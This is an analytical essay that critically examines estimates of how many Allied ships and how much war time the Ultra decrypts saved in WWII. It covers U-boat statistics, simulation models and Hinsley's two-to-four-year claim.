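The decrypts also saved ships indirectly by helping to sink U-boats that could have attacked again. On an average day on patrol, a boat had a 0.68 per cent chance of being sunk. Boats revealed their positions on about 10 per cent of days, and each time they did, the risk rose by 1.1 percentage points. Without decrypts, the daily risk would have been 0.68 − (0.10 × 1.1), or 0.57 per cent.

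Oehlen put this lower risk into a simulation that started with the actual U-boat fleet of December 1942. New boats joined at the historical rate, and boats moved between port and patrol as often as they really had. He ran it 100 times. In the middle result, an average of about six more U-boats were on patrol each day, which added up to 5,200 extra patrol days by the end of the war. He had separately estimated that each extra boat on patrol went with 0.019 more sinkings a day:

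5,200 × 0.019 = 99 ships

The two effects add up to 421 ships saved. U-boats sank 601 ships over the same period, so without decrypts they would have sunk 1,022. The decrypts prevented 41 per cent of that total.

Some of the steps probably make this total too high. Boats often revealed their positions more than once in six days, so the first calculation counts some days twice. The 676 boats spent about 75,700 days on patrol. If a boat had a 10 per cent chance of revealing its position each day, 47 per cent of patrol days (1 − 0.9⁶) would fall within six days of a revelation. Counting each of those days once gives 255 ships instead of 322. The right correction could be smaller, because Oehlen's estimate already includes boats that had recently revealed their positions, or larger, because revelations probably came in clusters.

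The second calculation uses a rate of sinkings from the whole war, including the years when U-boats were most successful. From December 1942, they sank only 0.0089 ships per day on patrol. Adding back the 322 ships raises this rate to 0.013, and using it would reduce the indirect saving from 99 ships to 68.

| Calculation | Saved by diversion | Saved by sinking U-boats | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
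| Oehlen's estimate | 322 | 99 | 41% |
| Smallest effect after reweighting | 245 | 99 | 36% |
| Each patrol day counted once | 255 | 99 | 37% |
| Lower rate of sinkings for extra U-boats | 322 | 68 | 39% |
| All three changes | 194 | 68 | 30% |

The same figures also lower the estimate of how much each revelation weakened a U-boat. Oehlen's 80 per cent is the fall of 0.72 as a share of an average that the decrypts had already lowered. As a share of the 1.3 ships per 100 days that the boats would have sunk without diversions, the fall is about 55 per cent.

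A convoy diverted away from one U-boat might also meet another, as SC48 did in October 1941. In Oehlen's comparison, this would count as a success against the first boat and could also raise sinkings in the comparison group. Adding up the effect on each boat would then exaggerate the number of ships saved. Oehlen repeated the analysis using only comparison boats at least 200 kilometres away, then at least 500, and found similar results. But even a slow convoy could cover 500 kilometres in two days, so the test doesn't rule out this exaggeration.

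The simulation also leaves out most of the ways people would have responded. The Allies might have moved more escorts to the Atlantic, and Dönitz might have kept his boats there in the summer of 1943 if they had been doing better. Oehlen does consider that heavier early losses would have left fewer merchant ships to sink later. He thinks this would have mattered little, because U-boats sank only a small share of the ships on each voyage and the Allies could have built more, having cancelled hundreds of shipbuilding contracts before the war ended.

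On the other hand, he points out that his simulation ignores the loss of U-boat tankers. Including those losses would increase the number of ships saved, though perhaps not by much, since decrypts could have helped to find only five of the sixteen tankers.

### A check against other navies

Oehlen also compared German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones. When the Allies regained access to Shark, their access to the other two navies' messages did not change. Over the following months, German submarines sank about 0.8 fewer merchant ships a day relative to the others, a reduction of 32 per cent. He thinks this supports the simulation.

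The comparison with Italian and Japanese submarines is weaker support than it appears. Those submarines were sinking so few ships that their daily average changed by only 0.05. Nearly all of the 0.8 is therefore the fall in sinkings by German submarines after December, which has the same confounders as any comparison between months. One is the B-Dienst's loss of the main convoy cipher, which began only a day after the date Oehlen used for when the Allies could read Shark again.

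### Does a 40 per cent reduction make Ultra decisive?

Oehlen calls the effect "a decisive impact on the Battle of the Atlantic". If "decisive" means that the Allies would otherwise have won with heavier losses, his evidence is good. At an average of 16 deaths per ship, saving 421 ships would have saved about 6,700 lives. He puts the cost of replacing the ships at $16 billion in today's money, compared with at least $1.1 billion for the British code-breaking effort. Even if the true reduction was 30 per cent, Ultra was well worth its cost.

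The figures give much less support to the claim that the Allies would have lost the campaign. When the Allies were reading U-boat messages, U-boats sank 0.62 per cent of the ships on each convoy voyage. If decrypts prevented 41 per cent of losses, the rate without them would have been about 1.05 per cent. Over ten voyages, a ship's chance of being sunk would have been 10 per cent instead of 6 per cent, a serious difference for its crew. But about 99 of every 100 ships would still have arrived on any one voyage.

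Total losses lead to a similar conclusion. Another 421 sinkings would have raised the U-boats' average from 20 ships a month to about 35 between December 1942 and the end of the war. The Allies had kept the convoys running even when U-boats were sinking almost 100 ships a month, as they did during much of the 1942 blackout.

However, an average over two and a half years could hide a crisis in early 1943. Erskine thinks that Shark decrypts probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943 alone. That would be roughly 90 to 140 ships of the average size that U-boats sank. Oehlen's comparison with the Italian and Japanese navies implies only about 40 ships saved from mid-December to the end of January. Erskine's figure would make the decrypts far more important to that winter's convoys, but even he believes that the Allies would eventually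 have defeated the U-boats without them.

Oehlen's estimate also does not cover the second half of 1941, when the Allies had the fewest alternatives to Ultra. His odd-even comparison includes convoys from August of that year but combines them with convoys from the end of 1942 onwards. His records of individual U-boat positions begin only in December 1942.

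## Rerunning a campaign in a model

Comparing real U-boats or convoys with one another cannot show how the Atlantic campaign would have gone if the Allies had never read Shark, because both sides would have fought differently for years. No convoys from that other war exist to compare with the real ones, so researchers have to simulate them. Oehlen did this for one step of his estimate, when he simulated U-boat numbers. Others have modelled whole campaigns, usually in six steps:

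1. Write down the rules of the campaign, such as how far a U-boat can see and how long repairs take.
2. Choose the numbers in the rules, from records where possible and otherwise by finding the values that best reproduce what happened.
3. Check the model against events that played no part in choosing those numbers.
4. Remove the factor in question and change as little else as possible, in line with the minimal-rewrite rule.
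5. Run the model many times if it includes chance events.
6. Report the range of results as well as the average.

### U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay

Most Atlantic U-boats sailed from ports in occupied France and had to cross the Bay of Biscay, where British aircraft hunted them. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) models the campaign from January 1942 to January 1944 as a flow of boats between four states. In any month a boat was at sea, crossing the Bay, in a French port or sunk. New boats arrived from Germany, and a tanker U-boat could keep about ten others at sea for an extra month.

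If B boats were in port, the number repaired in a month was:

Boats repaired = 40 × (1 − e^(−B/40))

With 40 boats in port, the yards repaired about 25, and with 106 they repaired only 37. By 1943 a boat that returned to France could therefore wait months to sail again.

For the boats on patrol, McCue calculated convoy losses as follows:

Ships sunk = 0.8 × U-boats on patrol × area each boat searched × convoys at sea × (1 + share compromised) / area of ocean

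A U-boat sank an average of 0.8 ships each time it found a convoy. It searched 312 square miles an hour by day and 176 by night, or about 176,000 a month if days and nights were equally long. In late 1942 there were on average 7.6 convoys in 3 million square miles of ocean, and German code-breakers had compromised 3 per cent of them. At those rates, each boat on patrol would sink about 0.37 convoyed ships a month.

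In McCue's model, 1,703 merchant ships were sunk, compared with 1,650 in reality. The totals are close partly because 1,379 of the 1,703 were ships sailing alone, and McCue had fitted a curve to the actual losses of such ships. The convoy losses are a better check, because McCue took the constants for them from wartime studies, such as Behrens's, and did not adjust them to improve the fit. The model gave 324 convoy losses, and the actual number was 320.

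McCue also showed that adjusting the constants could improve the match with history, but only by making U-boats find convoys more easily at night than by day and having tankers refuel five boats instead of ten. These errors cancelled out in the totals but might not in a counterfactual, because removing the tankers, for instance, would remove one error and leave the other. He therefore kept the constants that evidence supported.

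He then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Merchant ships sunk | Difference from 1,703 |
|---|---|---|
| No tanker U-boats | 1,219 | −484 |
| U-boats do not search in packs | 1,547 | −156 |
| No convoy escorts | 1,783 | +80 |
| No air patrols over the Bay, and U-boats cross on the surface | 1,848 | +145 |
| French ports can repair twice as many boats | 1,859 | +156 |
| Twice as many tankers | 2,050 | +347 |

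The result for air patrols depends on how the Germans would have responded. U-boats travelled slowly under water, so a submerged crossing could take five days instead of one. If the patrols had disappeared but the U-boats had kept submerging, they would have sunk less than 2 per cent more ships. If they had crossed on the surface and spent the extra days hunting, the increase would have been about five times as large. Most of the patrols' value therefore came from the time U-boats wasted avoiding them. A model in which the Germans never changed their behaviour would have underestimated that value.

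The figure for escorts is much less believable. Without escorts, the U-boats in the model are no longer lost attacking convoys, but they still sink only 0.8 ships each time they find a convoy, so convoy losses rise by just 20 ships in two years. Real U-boats facing no escorts would surely have stayed and sunk more.

McCue concluded that Enigma decrypts were the most important aid to the Bay patrols, because they let the Allies destroy the tankers. But the model includes German code-breaking and not Allied code-breaking. The 484 ships are his estimate of what the tankers were worth to Germany from the beginning of 1942, whereas the Allies sank most of the tankers in the summer of 1943, usually without the help of recent decrypts. Estimating Ultra's contribution would require working out which tankers would have survived without it, and for how long.

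### Signals intelligence on a chessboard

McCue later built a simpler model that did include Allied decrypts. McCaffrey (2000), in *An Analysis of the Influence of Signals Intelligence Through Wargaming*, describes it and turns it into a game. The North Atlantic is a board of eight columns and five rows, and each turn is a day. Convoys cross the board while wolf packs of 12 U-boats move around it at random.

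A pack sights a convoy when it lands on the same square, and then has a one-in-three chance each day of starting an attack. The convoy has a one-in-three chance of escaping. If the B-Dienst has compromised a convoy, a pack heads straight for it. Ultra gives the Allies an extra one-in-three chance each day of saving a convoy that a pack has sighted, or is heading for, but has not yet attacked. The score is the number of attack-days, so a pack of 12 U-boats that attacks for two days scores 24.

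McCue ran each month from July 1942 to May 1943 24 times. In seven of the eleven months, the actual number of attack-days fell within the middle half of the results. He then removed each side's intelligence. The Allies could read Shark in only the last five of these months, for which his averages add up as follows:

| Attack-days, January to May 1943 | Without the B-Dienst | With the B-Dienst |
|---|---|---|
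| Without Ultra | 947 | 1,373 |
| With Ultra | 806 | 1,150 |

Ultra reduced attack-days by about 15 per cent whether or not the Germans were reading convoy ciphers. Yet when McCue simulated an average month, with four packs and eight convoys, Ultra completely cancelled the advantage that the B-Dienst gave the Germans. McCaffrey reports both results without explaining why they differ. The gap in the table is too large to be due to chance, so this model alone is not enough to support a claim about how the two code-breaking services offset each other.

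McCue estimated that the loss of Ultra would have cost the Allies about 32 more ships in those five months. Erskine's estimate is much higher, implying that Ultra saved roughly 90 to 140 ships in December and January alone. The model's rules probably explain much of the difference. Ultra can help a convoy only after a pack has sighted it or set out after it, so the Admiralty cannot use decrypts to steer convoys around a waiting patrol line, which was their main use.

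McCaffrey, a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to see whether human decisions would change the results. In his version a person moved the convoys and a computer moved the packs. Thirty students and staff each played four games, in varying order so that practice would not favour one condition:

| Who had signals intelligence | Average attack-days |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 148.8 |
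| Allies only | 122.8 |
| Germans only | 196.8 |
| Both sides | 142.4 |

Across the games with and without Ultra, Ultra cut attack-days by 23 per cent, while German code-breaking raised them by 25 per cent. McCaffrey concluded that signals intelligence was significant but not the "make or break" factor some people had suggested.

The players may have had little chance to use Ultra well, because their screens showed only packs that were already attacking. They apparently could not see a waiting pack and plot a course around it. McCaffrey chose January 1943 because it had typical numbers of convoys and packs, but it was also the month his game reproduced worst. He had averaged 122 attack-days when he played that month himself 30 times to test the game, compared with an actual total of 47.

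Over all eleven months, those test games matched history suspiciously well. If a model's random variation is about right, the actual result should typically differ from the average by about one standard deviation, a measure of spread. In McCaffrey's games, the difference was less than half a standard deviation. A match that close would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries, so his games probably varied more than the real campaign would have. With a spread that wide, even a poor model could have passed the test.

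### What the range of results leaves out

McCaffrey's 23 per cent is an average of games that varied greatly. If the games were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 40 per cent. More players would have narrowed that interval, which covers only luck and differences between players. It does not account for any error in the assumption that Ultra gave a threatened convoy a one-in-three chance of escape each day.

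Suppose a U-boat pack needs two days to reach a convoy, and Ultra has a one-in-three chance of saving the convoy each day. Ultra then saves it 56 per cent of the time. If the true daily chance were one in six, Ultra would save it 31 per cent of the time, and if it were one in two, 75 per cent. Playing a million more games at one in three would give a very precise average, but it would not make the one-in-three estimate any more accurate.

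When an input is uncertain, a modeller can rerun the whole experiment for each plausible value and report the full range of results. This still leaves doubts about the model's rules, such as whether packs should wander at random. The best check is to build a second model with different rules, although the two models may agree because they share a mistake. McCaffrey's game used McCue's rules, so it could test only whether human players changed the result.

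### If the U-boats had used different tactics

A model can also show how much a campaign depended on something other than intelligence. In the winter of 1942–43, the most admired U-boat commanders slipped past a convoy's escorts and fired at individual ships from close range. British naval researchers worried that the boats might instead stay outside the escorts and fire at the convoy as a whole. They called this "browning", a shooting term for firing into a flock without choosing a bird.

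Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, simulated U-boat attacks on SC107, a convoy of 42 merchant ships that lost 15 in November 1942. They first reproduced the recorded attacks of 1–2 November, including the position of each boat and the time of each shot. They then replaced the attackers with two groups of eight boats, one on each side of the convoy, and had every boat fire four torpedoes at the convoy's centre. Each torpedo strayed by a random amount based on post-war measurements, and a ship took between one and four hits to sink, depending on its cargo.

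| | Actual attack | Simulated salvo |
|---|---|---|
| U-boats present | 14 | 16 |
| Torpedoes fired | 32 | 64 |
| Ships sunk | 15 | 29 |
| Ships sunk per U-boat | 1.07 | 1.81 |

The salvo sank about 70 per cent more ships per U-boat than the real battle did. In both cases, slightly less than one ship sank for every two torpedoes fired, so almost all of the gain came from having every boat fire. In the real battle, three of the 14 boats never fired, and many of the others had torpedoes left. The result therefore depends on whether 16 boats could have reached their positions at night, in Atlantic weather, without the escorts driving some of them off.

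In the simulation, the escorts barely react. Lloyd and colleagues defend this for a first attack because most of SC107's escorts had no radar that could find surfaced boats at that distance, but it would be harder to defend for a tenth. They discuss possible Allied responses, such as smaller convoys or extra escort groups, but do not model them. Convoy size also mattered. Against TM1, a convoy of nine tankers that lost seven in January 1943, salvos did about as well as the tactics the Germans actually used.

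Lloyd and colleagues still expect the Allies to have won in the Atlantic, though later and with heavier losses. Their result also affects the value of Ultra. If 14 U-boats found a convoy like SC107, they would sink 15 ships at the actual sinking rate and 25 at the simulated rate. A decrypt that kept the convoy away from those boats would therefore save ten more ships at the simulated rate, even though the code-breakers had done nothing differently. An estimate of Ultra's value applies only to the tactics and weapons that the two sides were using.

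### Reshuffling the Battle of Britain

A researcher can build an alternative campaign out of days that really happened instead of inventing rules for combat. Fagan, Horwood and colleagues did this for the air battle of 1940 in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*. Bootstrapping means drawing at random from a set of actual observations and returning each one to the set so that it can be drawn again. In the weighted version, some days are more likely to be drawn than others. A researcher can then simulate a German campaign that concentrated on airfields by drawing more often from the days when the Germans attacked airfields.

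Suppose a battle lasts ten days. The defender loses 20 aircraft on a day when the enemy attacks airfields and 10 on a day when it attacks cities, and is beaten if its total losses reach 170. If each day is equally likely to be either kind, the defender holds out in 83 per cent of the reshuffled battles. If each day has an 80 per cent chance of being an airfield day, it holds out in only 12 per cent. But if the threshold is 190 losses, the same change reduces its chances from 99 to 62 per cent.

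The actual battle presents the same problem, because nobody knows exactly what losses would have defeated Britain. Fagan and colleagues therefore gave results for different assumed chances of a British victory. If the actual chance was 50 per cent, an earlier German start and a concentration on airfields would have reduced it to less than 10 per cent, and if it was 98 per cent, they would have reduced it to 34 per cent. These figures support the view that German choices mattered a great deal, but they do not show how close Britain came to losing.

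Readers quoted in Legion Magazine objected that Germany was losing aircraft and crews faster than Britain, and that the Royal Air Force ended the battle stronger than it began. This is a reason to start from a high chance of British victory. Others asked why mathematicians had bothered to work out what everyone already knew. Niall MacKay, one of the researchers, replied that the battle was a test of the method, and that agreement with historians was good news. But that agreement is fairly weak confirmation of the method, because the historians had formed their opinions from the same events.

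Reshuffling keeps the model close to the evidence, because nobody has to guess how many aircraft a raid would destroy. But it cannot produce a day unlike any that occurred. A day taken from September also keeps September's pilots and tactics, even when the model places it after three weeks of airfield attacks that never took place. British commanders might have responded to such attacks by moving their squadrons further north, and reshuffling cannot show how well that would have worked.

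### Scoring counterfactual judgements

Someone has to choose a model's rules. People who make counterfactual claims about history never find out whether they were right, so Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) were interested in settings where the truth can be known. A simulated world is one, because its owner can go back, change one thing and run it again.

Using McCue's chessboard, a forecaster could study the rules and the results with Ultra, then estimate the chance that the packs would score more than 1,400 attack-days without Ultra. Suppose they do so in 40 of 100 reruns without Ultra. One way to score the estimate is to square its distance from the true frequency. A forecaster who said 50 per cent gets (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01, and one who said 90 per cent gets 0.25, which is worse. Over many questions, such scores would show whether people tend to exaggerate the effect of removing a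 single cause, and whether listing substitutes first makes them more accurate.

A forecaster could do well just by learning how the game works. Randomised trials provide real cases. A forecaster can estimate what would have happened to the treated group without treatment, and researchers can compare that estimate with what happened to the untreated group. But few trials involve an opponent who is trying to defeat the treatment, so a good record in trials is limited evidence of good judgement about a war.

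## From convoys and battles to the length of the war

A model of the Atlantic cannot show when Germany would have surrendered, because the date also depended on armies in Africa, Russia and France. Hinsley linked the convoys to the length of the war by argument, which he set out step by step in his 1992 lecture and again, more loosely, in his 1993 talk. Most later estimates either repeat his figure or respond to it.

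### Hinsley's argument

In Hinsley's 1992 version of the argument, Rommel would have followed up his victory at Gazala by taking Egypt in the summer of 1942 if the Allies had not had Ultra, and Britain would have lost Malta as a result. Even if the Allies had still landed in French North Africa that autumn, they would have cleared the coast and reopened the Mediterranean in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943, and would have had to postpone the Normandy landings.

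The Allies might instead have given up on the Mediterranean and prepared to cross the Channel as soon as possible, which the Americans had wanted all along, but the U-boats would have delayed them. Hinsley thought the Allies would still have won in the Atlantic eventually, by building more ships and sinking more U-boats, but not in time for a landing in 1944. He thought the landing might have had to wait until 1946.

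Setbacks in either Egypt or the Atlantic could therefore have delayed the invasion, which makes the argument harder to refute than one in which every step depends on the last. Showing that Rommel would have stopped short of Cairo removes only one cause of delay. But the Mediterranean would then have opened on time, and the U-boats and the difficulty of landing in France with poor intelligence would have to account for the whole delay.

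| Step | What the records can establish | What Hinsley had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rommel takes Egypt | Which decrypts the British had, and which supply ships they sank | How far Rommel would have got otherwise |
| Malta falls | That Malta held out while Britain held Egypt | Whether it could have done so without Egypt |
| The Mediterranean opens at least a year late | That the Allies cleared North Africa in May 1943 | How long they would have needed after losing Egypt |
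| U-boats delay the build-up in Britain | Sinkings, convoy routes and the dates of decrypts | How many more ships would have sunk, and how the Allies would have responded |
| The landings slip to 1946 | What Ultra told the planners about German divisions | Whether a landing in 1945 would have failed |
| Germany surrenders two to four years late | That the actual advance took 11 months | How long a later advance would have taken |

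Hinsley never showed how he got from a landing in 1946 to a total of two to four years. He said only that the Allies would have taken much longer to break through France and Germany than they really did. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2012), in *Alan Turing, Code-Breaker*, suggested that the struggle to reach Berlin might have taken twice as long if Germany had had more time to prepare. These assumptions give the following dates:

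| Landing | Length of the advance | German surrender | Added to the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1945 | 11 months | April 1946 | 11 months |
| May 1945 | 22 months | March 1947 | 1 year 10 months |
| June 1946 | 11 months | May 1947 | 2 years |
| June 1946 | 22 months | April 1948 | 2 years 11 months |
| June 1947 | 22 months | April 1949 | 3 years 11 months |

A landing in 1946 is enough to add two years to the war. Adding four years requires a landing in about 1947 and an advance that takes twice as long. The upper end of Hinsley's range therefore depends heavily on a land campaign that he hardly described.

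### How his figure varied

Well into the 1993 talk, Hinsley said that Ultra had shortened the war "by not less that two years and probably by four years". By the end he said something like two years, perhaps three, possibly four. The range had stayed the same, but his most likely figure seems to have fallen from four years to two. In his 1992 lecture, which he had prepared more carefully, he gave no total.

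Langhorne's memoir of Hinsley for the British Academy reports a still lower estimate. In it, Hinsley thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Bletchley's work, and possibly two. He often said that the U-boats would have caused serious shortages and "put another year on the war". People who quote "two to four years" as the official historian's verdict are using his highest estimate, which he gave in a talk to computer scientists.

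He was much more consistent about who would have won. When someone in the 1993 audience asked whether the Allies needed Ultra for victory, he replied that Germany could not have held out in the long run against the combined strength of the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. Popular accounts often leave this out. The BBC's article on Ferris's book attributes to the official history of British intelligence the view that Bletchley shortened the war by two to four years and that the outcome would have been uncertain without it. But Hinsley, who led the writing of that history, said in both talks that the Allies would have won without Ultra. His argument concerns only how long victory would have been delayed, so it doesn't support the much bigger claim that the outcome would have been uncertain.

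### Would Rommel have taken Egypt?

The best-informed challenge to the Egyptian step comes from Deutsch, who otherwise thought very highly of Ultra. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* (1978), he called it essential to victory in Africa but judged that Rommel's resources were so overstretched that he would scarcely have reached the Nile delta or Suez even if the Allies had lacked Ultra. He thought Ultra secured results in Africa that were probably coming anyway.

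Deutsch's point is weaker than it looks, because Rommel was short of supplies partly as a result of Ultra. Decrypts had been guiding attacks on his supply ships since the summer of 1941, so a counterfactual that removes Ultra but leaves him just as short of fuel keeps one of Ultra's effects. However, Rommel also had to move his supplies across hundreds of miles of desert, and he would have had to do so without Ultra too. A historian could narrow the disagreement by estimating how much more fuel would have reached Africa without the decrypts, and how much of it would have reached the front.

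Hinsley's next two steps have received less scrutiny than his earlier ones, although they need it more. He assumed that losing Egypt would automatically mean losing Malta, and he gave no reasons for setting the minimum delay in North Africa at a year. If Rommel had reached Cairo, his supply lines would have been even longer, and an Allied army landing in Morocco and Algeria would have been far behind him. That might have made the campaign quicker than Hinsley supposed. But the British would have lost the bases from which they attacked at Alamein, and an Allied army advancing from the west would have had to do most of the fighting alone.

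### How long could the U-boats have delayed the landings?

Mark Grimsley, an American military historian, tested the Atlantic step by itself in an article for HistoryNet, asking what would have happened if the Allies had never broken Shark, which the Germans called Triton. He took his estimate of the delay from Kahn, who had worked from shipping figures. Kahn thought the Mediterranean offensives would have come three months late and the Normandy landings some time in 1945. Even then, the Allies would have had to transfer ships from the Pacific, which would have delayed operations there too.

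Kahn's counterfactual removes much less intelligence than Hinsley's. In Kahn's version, the Allies still read the U-boats' signals in 1941, and the British still have the decrypts that helped them in Egypt. That explains some of the gap between their Mediterranean estimates of three months and a year. But for 1943 and 1944 the two men were considering the same battle, and Kahn's figures suggest a delay of months. Oehlen's later estimate of shipping losses supports this, since it implies that without the decrypts about 99 of every 100 ships would still have arrived on any one convoy voyage.

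Grimsley also argued that Germany could never have knocked Britain out of the war. British planners thought the country needed to import between 9.8 and 11.5 million tons of supplies a year, and the U-boats never came close to sinking that amount. By Grimsley's own figures, the Allies lost over 5.6 million tons of merchant shipping in about ten months of 1942. But comparing the two figures understates the danger, because the losses are measured in tons of ships, and a ship that survived could have delivered several cargoes a year. The high share of convoyed ships that arrived is better evidence that Britain would have survived.

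Without Enigma decrypts, the Allies might also have fared worse than Kahn's calculation suggests. In an interview for History of War's *What if the Allies Hadn't Cracked the Enigma Code?*, Dermot Turing, Alan Turing's nephew and a writer on Bletchley, pointed out that the British were very slow to accept that the Germans were reading their codes, and that Enigma messages finally convinced them. Without that proof, they might have gone on using the compromised convoy cipher after June 1943. He doubts that the turning point of mid-1943 would have come without the change of cipher. But the change came after Dönitz's withdrawal, so it could have mattered only from September, when the U-boats came back.

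Hinsley was willing to suppose that the U-boats would have delayed the invasion only until the spring of 1945, perhaps because the Allies would have taken ships from the Pacific. In that case, the further delay to 1946 depends on his belief that a landing in 1945 would have failed, or that the Allies would have foreseen this and waited, rather than on shipping.

### A landing in 1945

He had two kinds of reason for this belief. One was that Germany would have used the extra time to finish its coastal defences, bombard England with flying bombs and rockets, and bring new types of U-boat and jet aircraft into service. If the Allies had stayed out of the Mediterranean to save ships, Germany would also not have needed to keep large forces there.

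The other reason was that without Ultra the Allies would have landed knowing much less about the German forces. Before the landings they estimated that Germany had 58 divisions in the west, and Hinsley found only two gaps in their knowledge of these divisions that mattered in the fighting. Ultra had shown that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the area around Caen, but no source gave its exact position, and he considered this the decisive reason why the Allies failed to take the city in the first two days. They also did not expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division on the coast, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. Hinsley used these two gaps to suggest what the Allies would have faced without Ultra.

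The two gaps are useful evidence because they show how ignorance affected a real battle. In both cases it caused delay, but the landing succeeded. We also can't infer much from two gaps among 58 divisions about what would happen with twenty. Commanders who knew how little they knew would probably have planned for a larger force or a longer preliminary bombardment, or they might have called off the operation.

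Deutsch thought that Ultra helped the landings most by helping to deceive the Germans about where the Allies would land. The Allies invented an American army group in England that seemed ready to attack near Calais, and the Germans kept an army there to meet it, as well as nearly 20 divisions in Norway and Denmark. Decrypts let the Allies check that the Germans still believed the story. Deutsch considered it safe to assume that the Allies would have called off the landings if the Germans had seen through the deception, and that they would probably never have tried again if the landings had failed.

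The deception also relied on German spies whom the British had caught and were using to send false reports. Deutsch thought this system inconceivable without Ultra. Hinsley likewise told an audience in 1993 that reading the Abwehr's Enigma messages had let the British capture every spy who arrived. A letter in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* corrects him on the dates. The Abwehr was sending agents to Britain from September 1940, but Bletchley did not start reading its Enigma messages until December 1941. The British therefore caught the earliest spies without those particular decrypts, though without them they would have had much more trouble finding out whether Berlin trusted the spies.

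An earlier landing, at Anzio in Italy in January 1944, shows how hard it is to judge how a battle would have gone without Ultra. According to Hinsley, decrypts saved the beachhead that February by revealing the time, direction and scale of a German counter-attack. But the American commander, Mark Clark, later said that decrypts about approaching German divisions had persuaded him to dig in instead of pushing inland while the way was fairly clear. Deutsch suspected that this was an excuse, because the planners had already allowed for those divisions. If Clark was telling the truth, removing Ultra would take away both the warning that saved the beachhead and some of the caution that had kept it small.

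Hinsley's account of 1945 lists mostly German gains, but the Allies would also have gained from another year of war. They already commanded the sea and the air, American factories were still increasing their output, and in a longer war the Allies could have kept the shipbuilding contracts they actually cancelled. Bombing would have kept reducing German supplies of oil, which jets and tanks needed as much as older weapons did. Hinsley conceded that the western Allies would not have been idle, and asked who could say what strategies they would have pursued. The question is fair, but the estimate of at least two years depends on an assumption about those strategies.

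### The eastern front

He also left open whether, in the meantime, the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany, Germany would have defeated the Soviet Union, or the two would have reached a stalemate. He said that not even counterfactual historians could answer that. This leaves his estimate incomplete, because if Soviet armies had reached Berlin in 1946, the war in Europe would have ended then, whether or not anyone had landed in Normandy.

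By June 1944 the Soviet army had been advancing for most of a year, so a Soviet victory before 1947 seems at least as likely as a stalemate. It would probably have come more slowly, because Germany could have moved divisions east from France. HistoryNet points out that American supplies to the Soviet Union would also have been harder to deliver if more U-boats had survived. Deutsch even raised the possibility that Stalin might have made a separate peace, because he believed Stalin had waited until the Germans were swept out of France before committing himself to unconditional surrender.

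Removing Ultra might also have affected the eastern front directly. Hinsley said in 1993 that the British began sending Moscow a summary of their signals intelligence, disguised as reports from well-placed German officers, about a week after the German invasion. Around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing on decrypts too. The Soviets had good air reconnaissance and many spies of their own, and nobody has established how much the British material added.

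If the Soviet Union had won largely by itself without Allied access to Ultra, Ultra's main effect might have been on the postwar map of Europe. Soviet troops could have ended up on the Rhine, or beyond it, only a year or so later than they actually reached the Elbe. An estimate of how many years Ultra took off the war would miss most of the importance of that change.

### The atomic bomb

Someone asked Hinsley in 1993 whether the atomic bomb would have ended the war anyway. He answered that "strict, sensible, proper" counterfactual history could not take this into account because it was speculation. Still, he reasoned that the Allies would presumably have had the bomb, that Germany would have been far from beaten, and that using it there would in some respects have been more justified than using it on Japan. He concluded that the chances of its use were "quite high".

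His second answer was better than his first. There is no good reason to think that the American bomb project depended on Ultra, so the bomb stays in under the but-for test. Leaving it out would remove a second thing from history along with Ultra. Earlier in the same talk, he had told his audience to stick to possibilities that were practically available in the circumstances, and the bomb was available from August 1945.

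The bomb's likely effect is much less certain. The United States had very few bombs in 1945, and bomber crews would have had to cross German air defences to drop them. Hitler might have refused to surrender after losing several cities, and it is unclear whether anyone could have overthrown him. A longer U-boat war might also have led the Allies to move scientists, steel or aircraft to more urgent work. The bomb is therefore one of several ways the war could have ended.

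Suppose there is an even chance that the bomb would have ended the war in August 1945, three months after the actual German surrender, and an even chance that the war would have lasted three extra years. The average is:

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.625, or about 1.6 years

Nobody in this example thinks that the war would have lasted 1.6 years longer. It would have ended either much earlier than that or much later. The average also moves a long way with an assumption that no archive can settle:

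| Chance that the bomb ends the war after three months | Average added to the war |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.45 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| 80% | 0.8 years |

Two historians could agree about every convoy and division in France and still give figures that differ by a factor of three, because they disagreed about how Hitler would have reacted to an atomic bomb on Berlin. Their disagreement would be visible if they described the ending in which the bomb mattered and the ending in which it didn't separately, with a rough probability for each. Hinsley, Grimsley and Copeland all mention the bomb, but their figures cover only the ending in which it makes no difference.

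### Other verdicts

Grimsley himself concluded that the war might have lasted up to two years longer, until 1947, "barring the atomic bomb". If the Allies had landed in 1945, their advance would have had to take about twice as long as it really did for the war to last until then. Grimsley thought the Atlantic was the only campaign in which historians now regard Ultra as the decisive factor, so he reached something close to Hinsley's lower figure without the step in the argument about Egypt.

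Deutsch described Ultra's importance in stronger terms but made a less specific claim. He called it essential to the air battle of 1940, the U-boat war, the African campaign and the invasions of Sicily and Normandy, and said victory in the spring of 1945 was "unthinkable" without it. He declined to speculate beyond that date because he thought the subject became too hypothetical, so his claim is compatible with a delay of three months or three years. Calling Ultra essential in Africa is also hard to reconcile with his opinion that Rommel would have failed anyway, unless "essential" means only that the Allies could not have won there in the same way or at the same time without it.

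Ferris's estimate is the lowest. In a 2020 interview with CNN, which MyJoyOnline republished, he said that Bletchley probably made victory easier and several months quicker, and that to claim more was "just unrealistic". He stressed that intelligence cannot win a war without force, but Hinsley would have agreed, so this cannot explain why one estimate is several months and the other several years. Ferris's comment to the BBC that Germany had the better of the intelligence contest early in the war, because British communications were so insecure, is more relevant. If Ultra gave the Allies a clear advantage only later, when they were also gaining the advantage in ships, aircraft and men, it had less time to change the date of victory. Still, several months is about how much longer one would expect the war to have lasted without Ultra if the atomic bomb had been ready to end it in August 1945.

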